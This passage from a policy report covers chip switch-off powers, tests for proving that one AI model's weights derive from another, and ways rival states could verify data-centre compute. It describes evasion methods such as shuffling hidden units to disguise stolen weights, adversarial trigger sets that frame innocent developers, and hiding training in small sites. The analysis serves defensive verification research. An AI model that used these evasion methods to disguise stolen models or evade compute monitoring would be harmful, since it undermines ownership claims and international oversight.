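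Nayara lost about eight days of normal service, and the cutoff gave it a reason to depend less on Microsoft. It had already turned to an Indian provider, Rediff, for email. China has similarly been trying to replace NVIDIA's chips with its own. Each use of a switch-off power encourages customers to find suppliers without one, and so is likely to weaken the power.

### Notice, logs and a second key

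There is still a good case for switch-off powers between parties that share no court. Suppose the United States lets a company abroad buy 100,000 chips on condition that it does not rent them to a banned customer. If the company breaks its promise, an American court order may be unenforceable in that country, and sending people to seize the chips could be an act of war. Refusing to renew the chips' licences would stop them where they are. If the accusation proved false, the issuer could renew the licences the next day, although it could not give back the lost time. It could also halve the allowance instead of cutting it to zero.

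The issuer would decide whether the company had broken its promise, and would act on that decision before anyone else had heard the evidence. A buyer that can't avoid this can at least ask for limits on how the issuer uses the switch.

Requiring notice is the simplest limit on the power to switch computers off. The 90 days in the Colossus lease are long compared with the 30 days in Amazon's standard contract, or the less than two weeks that xAI gave customers in May before withdrawing several Grok models. But a tenant needs enough time to replace what it is losing, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, points out that the SpaceX agreements could end before replacement capacity arrives. A useful notice would also state the reason, so the tenant could respond or correct the problem.

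In a real emergency, such as a thief running a stolen model, 90 days is far too long. The parties could instead allow an immediate suspension that lapses after, say, 72 hours unless an outsider they both accept confirms it. At Anthropic's full rate, 72 hours of computing costs about $310 million. If the landlord had to refund that and pay a penalty whenever the outsider found the suspension unjustified, it would be less likely to use suspension as a bargaining tactic.

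Logs would help the parties establish who did what. Each command could carry a signature and a timestamp, and the controller could send a hash of the log to several outsiders every day, so that the controller could not rewrite the record. Under a licence system, the log would also have to record requests and refusals. Otherwise an issuer could stop a data centre by doing nothing and blame a technical fault.

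Giving a second key to a neutral party could prevent misuse, but the right arrangement depends on the type of switch. For remote disabling, the chip should stop only if both keyholders sign, so that neither the seller nor a thief with one key can stop it alone. For renewable licences, requiring both signatures would make matters worse, because either keyholder could stop the chip by refusing to sign. The owner is safer if either signature can renew the licence, because the chip then stops only when both keyholders refuse, though a thief with either key could keep it running.

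None of this would physically stop SpaceX from cutting the power in Memphis, whatever keys the chips require. For protection against that, Anthropic has to rely on penalties, a court that can act quickly, and having other chips ready. A second key is more useful for chips that the controller has sold and cannot reach. Even then, the buyer has to believe that the chip does not secretly accept a third key, and NVIDIA's denial of something very similar did not persuade China.

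## Can a disputed claim to model weights be proved?

A court can order a company to stop using stolen weights, but the owner first has to show that the company's model was derived from the stolen one. A hash cannot show this once someone has retrained the copy, so researchers have developed tests for similarities that survive retraining. Tests that compare the two sets of weights can give extremely strong evidence that the models are related, while those that use only the suspect model's answers make more mistakes.

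### An accuser, a suspect and a judge

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that many of the older tests follow. An accuser claims that a suspect's model was copied or derived from the accuser's. A judge then gives both models a trigger set, which is a set of test inputs the accuser prepared in advance, and compares their answers.

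The trigger set relies on either a watermark or a fingerprint. To add a watermark, a developer trains its model to give wrong answers to certain inputs. For example, it might teach an image classifier to label a few abstract paintings as frogs. A copy of the model will probably make the same mistakes, while an unrelated model is unlikely to. To take a fingerprint, the developer looks for inputs that its finished model already responds to unusually. Unlike fingerprinting, watermarking makes the model somewhat less accurate.

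The developer must prepare its claim before any dispute. It collects the trigger set and the expected answers, computes a commitment that covers these, the model and the developer's name, and obtains a timestamp for the commitment. If it later accuses someone, it shows all of this to the judge. The judge checks that the commitment matches what the developer has shown and is older than any commitment the suspect made for its own model. The judge also checks that both models give enough of the expected answers. Testing the suspect's model requires only ordinary access, so the suspect need not know about the test.

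The timestamp prevents a simple fraud. Someone who obtains a rival's model could find quirks in it and present them as their own fingerprint, but the rival's commitment would have an earlier timestamp.

The judge also has to decide how many expected answers are enough. A thief may have retrained the model until it gives only some of them, and a model that wasn't stolen will give a few by chance. Suppose the judge trains a model of its own with a trigger set of 100 inputs. The judge then trains five other models independently, which give 4, 6, 9, 12 and 14 of the expected answers, and five to imitate the first model, which give 62, 71, 80, 88 and 94. The table applies the three ways of setting a threshold that Liu and colleagues describe.

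| Rule for the threshold | Threshold here | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score of an independent model | 14 | The accuser, because an innocent model that scores 15 counts as stolen |
| Lowest score of an imitation | 62 | The suspect, because a thief who retrains the model until it scores 60 escapes |
| Average of all ten scores | 44 | Neither side as strongly |

Liu and colleagues consider the average the most sensible choice in practice. A suspect model that scores 50 would count as stolen under two of these rules and as not stolen under the other, so a judge who chose the rule after seeing the score would be choosing the winner. Liu and colleagues therefore say that the judge must fix one threshold for everyone before receiving any claim. Training ten comparison models is affordable for the image classifiers in their experiments but far too expensive for leading language models,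 for which a judge would have to rely on models that others have published.

### How an accuser can frame an innocent developer

Most designers of these schemes worried about thieves who disguise what they stole, but Liu and colleagues asked what a dishonest accuser could do. The procedure works only if no models except the accuser's and its copies give the expected answers, and the accuser can make that condition false.

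Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. An image that fools one classifier often fools others that do the same job, even if different people trained them. A dishonest accuser can fill its trigger set with such images. Independent models will then make the "expected" mistakes too, and the judge will take this as proof of theft. The accuser needs data similar to what the suspect will train on, but it can build the trigger set before the suspect's model exists, so the set's timestamp is genuine.

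Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes, 11 based on watermarks and five on fingerprints, and found that all of them follow the general procedure. They then attacked five well-known schemes by making false claims to classifiers they trained themselves and to the commercial model behind Amazon's image-recognition service, Rekognition. The claims succeeded against every scheme and every model in realistic conditions, so a judge who followed the rules would have found against Amazon even though it had copied nothing.

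The attack works because the accuser chooses the trigger set. One fix for watermarks is to require the developer to draw the inputs and their wrong labels from a public source of random numbers before training, under rules the judge has already published. The developer then could not search for images that other models also mislabel. This fix does not work for fingerprints, because a developer finds those by examining the finished model.

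To check a fingerprint claim, the judge could try the accuser's trigger set on several models that nobody suspects, and reject the claim if they also give the expected answers. This takes little effort if suitable models exist. But an accuser might still find inputs that fool the suspect's model and not the judge's sample, for instance if the suspect trained on unusual data. Liu and colleagues conclude that false claims will keep succeeding against such schemes unless someone finds a way to prevent inputs that fool many models at once.

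A trigger is much more convincing when nobody else could have known the answer. Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, cites Llama3-V, which a student team released in 2024. The developers of a Chinese model called MiniCPM suspected it was a copy of theirs. They had trained MiniCPM to read rare ancient Chinese inscriptions, and Llama3-V could read them too. An independent team would have had great difficulty getting the same training material. The dispute was resolved without a judge when two of Llama3-V's developers apologised and withdrew the model.

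### Comparing the weights themselves

An accuser has fewer ways to cheat if the judge can examine both sets of weights. A developer that trains a model from scratch first sets its weights to random numbers, which training then adjusts. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models began from separate random numbers. Zhu and colleagues call such models independent, even if both developers used the same training data.

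Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result. If someone swaps unit 5 with unit 900, along with all their connections, the model's output doesn't change. But retraining a copy doesn't reorder the units, so unit 5 of the copy still resembles unit 5 of the original. If two models were trained independently, unit 5 of the first resembles unit 5 of the second no more than it resembles the second model's other units in that layer.

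In the simplest version of the test, the tester makes 99 copies of model A, shuffles the hidden units of each copy at random, and measures how similar the original and each copy are to model B. If the models are independent, the original order is just another random order, so it has exactly a 1 in 100 chance of being the most similar of the hundred. That chance is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent.

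More shuffles allow smaller p-values, but reaching one in a million would take almost a million comparisons. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a faster version, which pairs each unit of A with the most similar unit of B and measures how closely the pairs follow the original order. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely, so the tester can calculate the p-value with a standard formula and then combine the results from all the layers.

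They tried the tests on 21 public models with the same design as the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. These models form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related, and the tests found all 69. For several of these pairs the p-value was smaller than 10<sup>-307</sup>, too small for the software to store. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had retrained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the amount Meta had used. The tests correctly classified Llama 2 and the original Llama as independent, although Meta made both.

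The p-value is exact only if the training method treats all hidden units in a layer alike, as standard methods do. A method that made some units learn faster because of their position would break this condition. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, would also break it, but Zhu and colleagues extend the proof to cover dropout, and developers of language models now rarely use it. Only one of the two models has to meet the condition, so a developer that trained its own model in the usual way can test another party's model without trusting what that party says about it.

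The exact test is easy to evade, however. A thief can shuffle the stolen model's hidden units, which takes almost no effort and does not change the model's answers. The test would then probably not give a small p-value. A large p-value is therefore not good evidence that two models are independent, though a very small one is strong evidence that they are related. The exact test also requires both models to have the same design.

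Zhu and colleagues developed a more robust test for models that someone may have disguised. In most current language models, each hidden unit makes two calculations and multiplies the results. A thief who shuffles one set of calculations must apparently shuffle the other in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The tester therefore pairs up the units of the two models twice, once using each calculation, and checks whether the pairings agree. If the models are related, the pairings should agree whatever order the units are in.

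This test lacks the mathematical guarantee. Its result behaved like a p-value on the 141 independent pairs and was almost zero for every related pair, but Zhu and colleagues have no proof that this will always hold. They also cannot list every way a thief might disguise a stolen model. However, the test works on models with different designs. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had reused to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, and it still detected a relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

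A judge using the robust test would still need to set the threshold carefully. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design and data but different starting random numbers, and compared them at four stages. At the last stage, the test gave a p-value of 0.027. A judge using 0.05 as the threshold, as many scientists do, would have wrongly called the models related. Related models produce much smaller p-values, so a judge could set the threshold at one in a billion and still identify nearly all of them.

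The parties would also have to agree on what counts as derived. Under the definition that Zhu and colleagues use, a model distilled from another model's outputs is independent, because its developer trained it from its own random starting weights. Liu and colleagues count such a model as stolen. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by taking weights that Alibaba had published and training them further on answers from DeepSeek's own model, R1. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, the result is derived from Alibaba's model but independent of R1, although it learned its style of reasoning from R1. Their test therefore could not settle the distillation accusations between the United States and China.

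### When the tester can only ask questions

A company that sells access to a model can keep its weights secret, leaving an accuser with only the model's answers to work with. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the suspect model and its alleged parent the same short random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They also compare the suspect with several control models that are not its parents, because any two models sometimes agree. They conclude that the suspect derives from the alleged parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more often than with every control.

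*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared mistakes, much as a teacher might compare the wrong answers of two pupils suspected of cheating. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the researchers select 40 that the alleged parent model confidently gets wrong and that an unrelated model tends not to get wrong in the same way. They ask each question several times with the options in a different order, in case a model tends to choose A whatever the answer beside it. In one comparison, a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B chose the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 questions, compared with 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba trained separately.

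*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) uses 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is". It lists the 20 tokens that each model ranks as most likely to come next and measures how much the lists overlap. Most of the results use the model's internal state just before it answers, which an outsider cannot see. But the test worked about as well with only the five most likely tokens in the final output, which some services reveal.

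| Test | Reported results | What its designers do not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | 90–95% of the pairs they flagged were really related; they found 80–90% of related pairs, in collections with over 600 models | That it works against a developer who is trying to evade it |
| Zhang and colleagues (Stemma) | 87.8% of related pairs found, with false alarms for 1% of unrelated pairs | That a score alone justifies attributing a model to someone or taking action against them |
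| Wu and colleagues (TokenPrint) | True parent among the top two of 33 candidates for all five models tested, but first for only one | That a score alone proves how someone trained a model |

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is too high for screening many models. If an auditor used Stemma to check 1,000 unrelated models and ten derived ones, it could expect about ten false alarms and nine correct detections, so more than half of the accused developers would be innocent. The rate is less worrying when an accuser already has another reason to suspect a particular model.

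The error rates also depend on how the suspect's service presents questions to its model. Zhang and colleagues tried Nikolić and colleagues' test on their own set of models, many of which received each question inside a chat template, the standard text that chatbots wrap around a user's message. The test ranked a related pair above an unrelated one only 55.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When every model received plain text, this rose to 98.8 per cent, slightly better than Stemma's 96.5 per cent. A suspect that controls its own service can choose whether the tester's questions reach the model inside a template or as plain text.

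TokenPrint can wrongly indicate shared weights when models share only training data. Models trained on identical data but sharing no weights had an average overlap of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for retrained models and their parents, and 0.22 for models with no known connection. The first two averages each cover only three pairs, but Wu and colleagues found the same effect of shared data in models from several other organisations. Two companies' models trained on the same public collection of web pages could therefore overlap more than a stolen, retrained model and its original.

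The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not said whether it is based on another. *Forty Questions* (2026) compared Palmyra X5's one-word answers to 96 questions with those of other models. Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. The paper concludes that the two models answer alike, but not that one derives from the other. It also notes that Writer bills a one-line question as 243 tokens, which suggests that the service adds hidden text that could affect the answers.

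Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their methods against a developer who was trying to avoid detection. Such a developer might recognise the test questions, especially if they come from a public exam, and train the model to answer them differently. Query tests are therefore most useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. A court could then order the suspect to let an expert run a weight test in confidence, so that the accuser would see the result but not the weights.

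### Pangu and Qwen

A dispute in July 2025 shows how little a test can settle when nobody has agreed to accept its result. On 30 June the Chinese company Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, which it said it had trained from scratch. Within days, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) accused Huawei of building the model from Qwen2.5-14B, which its Chinese rival Alibaba had published in 2024. The paper was effectively anonymous, because it lists six names but no affiliation except "Honest AGI Community".

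The alleged method is called upcycling. A developer duplicates parts of an ordinary model to make a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parts for each token, and then trains the new model further. Upcycling is common and saves much of the cost of training from scratch. Alibaba has used it on its own models.

Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the numbers are spread in each of the four grids that control attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to each other. They plotted this spread from the first layer to the last, giving four curves per model, and calculated the correlation between different models' curves, where 1 means exactly the same shape. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs among the twelve models compared were between 0.3 and 0.7. Models with known parents, including one that Alibaba had upcycled, had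 curves very similar to their parents'.

Huawei's AI laboratory denied on 5 July that it had made Pangu by further training another company's model, and said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Critics argued online that the statistic was too crude and that unrelated models could also score highly.

The criticism had some merit. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so each curve has only 48 points, and neighbouring layers are often similar. Two curves that both rise gently will correlate strongly even if the models are unrelated. Zhu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, compare thousands of units in every layer. Yoon and colleagues also found correlations of up to 0.9 between different Qwen models, not far below the 0.927 for Pangu, and had no theory to show how often independent models would correlate that strongly.

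Later research partly supports each side. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tried the statistic in a study of more than 110 pairs of models. The statistic often failed to distinguish unrelated models from models of different sizes in the same series, but it gave high scores to models that shared a parent, the relationship Yoon and colleagues alleged. Zhang compared the statistic with four other tests on a standard benchmark, and only Zhang's own test got a perfect score. Yoon and colleagues' analysis was therefore a good reason to investigate Huawei's model, but too weak to prove the accusation.

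Better tests could have been run on the same public files. Zhu and colleagues had published their robust test that February, and it can compare models with different designs. In August, a month after the dispute began, Zhang published another test, which can detect upcycling and finishes within an hour on an ordinary PC.

Zhang's test compares the tables in which two models store a list of numbers for each token. It finds the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's. This rotation comes close to reordering the table's columns if the models are related, and looks random if they are not. The test gives a score, c, for how close the rotation is to a reordering, with a maximum of n for a table with n columns. The p-value is at most about n! × e<sup>-c²/2</sup>. The factor n! is the number of possible orders, and it corrects for the tester picking the best of them.

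Zhang tried this on a small Qwen model after deleting its table and retraining the model with a different set of tokens. This is relevant to Pangu, which doesn't use Qwen's tokens either. For a model with 896 columns, any score below about 102 could be chance. After 1.6 billion tokens of retraining, the score was 94.5, so the test found nothing. After 3.3 billion, it was 179.6, which gives a p-value of about 10<sup>-4750</sup>. The new table had largely recovered the old arrangement because the rest of the model still depended on it.

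Adding noise to the weights does not seem to be a practical way to avoid detection. When Zhang added enough to make two models almost useless, the test scores stayed above 99 per cent of the maximum. The test also identified the model that Alibaba was known to have upcycled. It did not flag independent models trained on the same data, but it did flag models that started from the same random numbers. Two developers who happened to use the same software and settings could therefore produce models that look related, even if neither copied the other.

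Zhang tested Pangu Pro MoE as one of 25 models compared in pairs, and listed it as "of unclear origin". Zhang wrote that the method is not designed to accuse anyone directly. It cannot show which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third. Publication dates or timestamped commitments have to establish that. The order is clear here because Alibaba published its model about nine months before Huawei did.

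Neither Huawei nor Alibaba asked a court, an arbitrator or an independent expert to decide the dispute. Both sets of weights were public, so any expert could have tested them without help from either company. But the companies had not agreed on a test, a threshold or a person whose finding they would accept, so no result could bind them.

### Was the copying allowed?

Even conclusive proof that Pangu descends from Qwen would not have shown that Huawei had no right to use Qwen. Alibaba published Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the model and sell the result if they include the licence, keep existing copyright notices and mark the files they changed. If Huawei did start from Qwen, its offence may have been failing to give credit and misdescribing its own work. Yoon and colleagues also alleged a copyright violation. To prove one, Alibaba would have needed to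 show that Huawei broke the licence and that copyright protects weights, which remains unsettled.

The parent model's developer may not be the injured party. In January 2024 someone leaked a model called Miqu-70B, and Zhu and colleagues' test confirms that it derives from Meta's Llama 2. Meta's licence generally allowed others to retrain that model. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, had already acknowledged that Miqu was an early Mistral model retrained from Llama 2, and that a customer's employee had leaked it. If anyone had a complaint about the leak, it was Mistral, but a judge who treated descent as ownership would have awarded the model to Meta.

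Proof of descent is stronger evidence of wrongdoing when the original developer never published or licensed its weights, because the suspect then has no obvious innocent explanation for having a related model. But the weights do not show who took them, or whether the suspect knew they were taken. The suspect may have bought the model from someone who claimed to have trained it. Under US trade-secret law, the suspect's knowledge could decide the case. Evidence of that knowledge, and of who took the weights, would have to come from access logs, emails, contracts and witnesses.

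## Can rivals check what a data centre is running?

Suppose two rival governments agree that neither will train an AI model using more than a set number of operations. Each then has to show the other what its data centres are doing, but neither wants to reveal its models, data or code. Each also assumes the other may cheat.

Baker and colleagues divide this problem into four tasks. The verifier (the party doing the checking) has to confirm that the operator did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that the operator's known data centres did no other large jobs, and that it has no hidden data centres. A cheat will look for whichever task the verifier does worst, so even a perfect check on declared work is of little use if nobody is looking for hidden data centres.

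Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months. To catch much smaller jobs, a verifier would have to monitor people's home computers too, because a hundred high-end gaming chips have about as much computing power as 33 H100s.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to collect evidence, which they call layers. Three use equipment and three rely on people.

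| Layer | What the verifier examines | Who installs or runs it | What an evader would have to do | Readiness in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The code, model and data that each chip uses | The chip maker, during manufacture | Break the chip's security, or get the maker to build in a flaw | Weaker versions are common, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Both sides, using equipment that both have examined | Send data by a route without a tap, or disguise it as declared work | Nobody has a complete method for analysing the data, and the best taps need redesigned hardware |
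| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Both sides, using equipment that both have examined | Make forbidden work look like declared work, or do the declared work on fewer chips than expected | Meters exist, but methods for interpreting them are incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | The verifier, with the operator's cooperation | Use only loyal staff, or frighten the others into silence | Could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work |
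| Interviews | What staff reveal under questioning | The verifier, with the operator's cooperation | Prepare staff to lie consistently | Could start soon, with the same uncertainty |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacked computers | Each government alone | Keep the secret from foreign spies | Already in use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Security features in the chips would give the verifier the most detailed view. They would extend the attestation described earlier by having the chip sign a certificate for each job, recording the code and data used and the result. The chip would also count its certificates, so that the operator could not delete one unnoticed. Britain's AI Security Institute has used similar features in a pilot with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing confidential information,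 though those parties were cooperating.

This layer is weak because the chip under suspicion also produces the evidence. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Makers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after building the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each.

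Network taps avoid this problem because they are separate devices, but Baker and colleagues estimate that one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds. The verifier could therefore store only a random sample of the data, and would have to work out from it whether the chips ran only the declared program.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping only the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A device would send the verifier hashes of all the traffic, while the operator kept the original data. The verifier would later pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that its declared work accounts for it. If one record in a thousand were false, checking 3,200 records would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one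 false record.

This would make it hard to get the results of a secret job out of the building, though it would not stop the job from running. Cankaya and colleagues expect developing a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their design builds partly on the "digital perimeters" that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed in its July 2025 report, *Verification for International AI Governance*.

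Analogue sensors are simpler to install but give vaguer evidence. A power meter cannot directly count operations, because a chip may run at less than 1 per cent of its top speed or at around 90 per cent, depending on the job and how well the program is written. It may still help to distinguish types of work. Ansari reports that software using measurements such as power and network traffic identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But Ansari found no systematic test of whether this works when an operator disguises its training as something else. Researchers have begun to collect data for such tests. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings from NVIDIA H200 chips in which some training was hidden inside declared work for customers.

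The layers that rely on people take advantage of how hard it is to keep a large project secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini names 1,254. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, the operator would regularly send its staff to a nearby office secured by the verifier. If everyone went and stayed equally long, the operator could not tell who had reported something. Staff could also expose attempts to tamper with the taps and sensors. But a determined government could give the secret work to a few loyal people and watch them closely, and it would need fewer of them as AI took over more of the engineering.

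### What inspectors can do before the technology is ready

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, argues that giving inspectors more access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. If a chip cannot reliably monitor its own activity, for example, the operator can let foreign inspectors into the data centre.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a strict version of such checks. States would gather their chips into monitored sites with tamper-proof cameras and continuous physical access for inspectors. If the inspectors could not tell what some of the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off and let the inspectors confirm that they stayed off. As a last resort, the operator would shut down the whole site.

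Inspectors can replace verification technology much better under an agreement that halts all work than under one that allows some kinds of work and forbids others. They can count chips, look for extra cables and check that a machine has no power, so they could enforce a complete halt with little new equipment. But a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to read the operator's code and data, which the operator wants to avoid.

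Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals, including Scher and Thiergart's and the Oxford Martin report. Both of these rely on inspectors, cameras, inspections on demand, and equipment inside and outside the chips. According to their comparison, Scher and Thiergart also include kill switches and limits on the chips' speed and numerical precision, but the Oxford report does not. This difference matters to operators because a verifier with a kill switch can punish them as well as observe them.

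Ansari sorted 20 measures by how close they are to use. The table gives examples, with the few time and cost estimates that Ansari cites.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspections; power monitoring; cloud companies' billing records; analysis of trade data | No estimate |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Software that checks a chip's location; registers of chips; identity checks on cloud customers | Location checks: less than $1 million over several years, using several dozen servers |
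| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; proof of how a model was trained; a secure processor that monitors the chip | Counting operations: up to eight years in all, as mentioned earlier; a well-protected secure processor: possibly several years |
| Speculative | Requiring several governments to sign before a large training run can start | No estimate |

Most of the measures that are most important for a treaty still need research. Ansari also warns that governments may not have long to develop them. Chip controls work partly because only a few companies can make advanced chips, and more companies may be able to make them before the new equipment is common.

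### Finding data centres that nobody declared

Verifiers cannot tap or inspect a site they do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could keep track of new chips fairly well, because almost all advanced ones pass through the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and only three companies make the fast memory they need. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Finding chips that owners already have is harder, and gets harder as the forbidden amount of computing shrinks.

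Cooling equipment is the main sign of a data centre in satellite images. A program by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre in its test that used more than 10 megawatts, but missed all four that used less. The table shows how the visible signs fade as a site gets smaller. The last column is calculated by assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's usual top speed in training.

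| Size of site | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 H100s | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 290 days |

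The strictest of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A site too small for satellites to pick out could break that limit within a month. Someone evading the ban might also divide the work among several small sites. Ansari reports that companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections.

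Sales records can help account for chips that satellites miss. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million leading AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, with about a million left untraced. That remainder is only a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. They say nobody could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state were actively hiding its chips, although a site with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

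### How a weak referee can settle a dispute between two strong computers

Refereed delegation, a method from computer science, lets a referee check a declared job with a less powerful computer than the one that did it. It works when two parties have done the same job and got different answers. The referee finds the first step at which they disagreed and checks only that step.

Suppose an operator says that a training run of one million steps produced certain weights, but a second party repeats the run and gets different weights. Both runs started from the same file, so the hashes of their weights match at step 0, but they differ at step 1,000,000. To find where the runs diverged, a referee asks each party for the hash of its weights at step 500,000. If the hashes match, the runs diverged in the second half, and the referee next asks for the hashes at step 750,000. If they differ, the runs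 diverged in the first half, and the referee next asks for the hashes at step 250,000.

Each question halves the interval, so about 20 questions are enough to search 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) steps. The referee then has a single step that both parties started with the same weights but finished with different ones. At least one of them must have calculated it wrongly, so the referee repeats the step to see whose answer is right.

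Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published this halving method for ordinary computer programs in 2013. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to AI models, whose weights take much longer to hash. For a model with 8 billion parameters, hashing the weights and the other data needed to continue training took around 15 seconds, so doing it after each of a million steps would take almost six months on one computer.

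In the Verde system, the parties therefore save their work at, for example, only 100 points during the run. Each sends the referee all 100 hashes at once. The referee finds the first interval in dispute, and the parties repeat only that part of the run, saving 100 points within it. For a million steps, this takes three rounds instead of 20, and each party repeats only about 1 per cent of the training. But the saved work takes up a few terabytes of storage for the model with 8 billion parameters.

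Verde's referee has to repeat at most one operation from a training step. A step consists of many operations, such as multiplying two grids of numbers, and the parties also hash the inputs and outputs of each. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ. If they disagree about its inputs, the referee uses earlier hashes to determine who is right. If they disagree only about its output, the referee repeats the operation, which takes roughly a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

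The method guarantees that an honest party wins, even against several cheats. It fails if everyone cheats, and if they all give the same false answer, no dispute arises. Rival governments are unlikely to collude in this way, so the method suits them. They also need very little trust in the referee, because anyone with the inputs can repeat the disputed operation.

Getting a second party to repeat the run is harder for rivals, because that party needs the operator's code and data, and as much computing power as the original run used. A verifier could use less computing power by repeating only randomly chosen parts of the run, on computers that both sides guard.

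### Why the results must match bit for bit

Refereed delegation works only if two honest parties always get exactly the same numbers. Normally they do not, because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds the result to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

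AI chips split long sums among thousands of circuits, and different chips split them differently. This makes their results differ slightly, and even one tiny difference changes the whole hash. The referee would then find a "first disagreement" between two parties who had both followed the rules.

Arun and colleagues solved this with RepOps, a software library that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. Chips run more slowly with RepOps because they can't use the most efficient order for their hardware.

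| Job | NVIDIA chip | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters | A100 (40 GB) | 67% |
| The same job | T4, an older and smaller chip | 374% |
| Running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters | A100 (80 GB) | 98% |
| Fine-tuning that model | A100 (80 GB) | 126% |
| Training DistilBERT, a much smaller model | A100 (40 GB) | 312% |

This is expensive for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but it takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof that the calculation was correct. Arun and colleagues say producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself. For a model with only 125 million parameters, proving a single training step took about 15 minutes.

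The 2025 version of RepOps worked on only one chip at a time and used a more precise number format than most developers now use. In *OPEN-1B*, a team including some of the same researchers trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on a cluster of chips (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). Anyone can repeat any step of the training on a single ordinary computer and get identical results. To make this possible, the team also had to fix the order of the training data and how the chips combine their results.

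Developers have other reasons to want repeatable results, such as finding errors, and the slowdown involved may be shrinking. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites work in which fixing the order of additions slowed matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, by about 20 per cent. It also reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic. But Donaghy and colleagues point out that a deterministic system, which gives the same result each time on the same machine, may give a different one on another type of chip. A foreign verifier might therefore need the same type of chip as the operator to check the operator's work.

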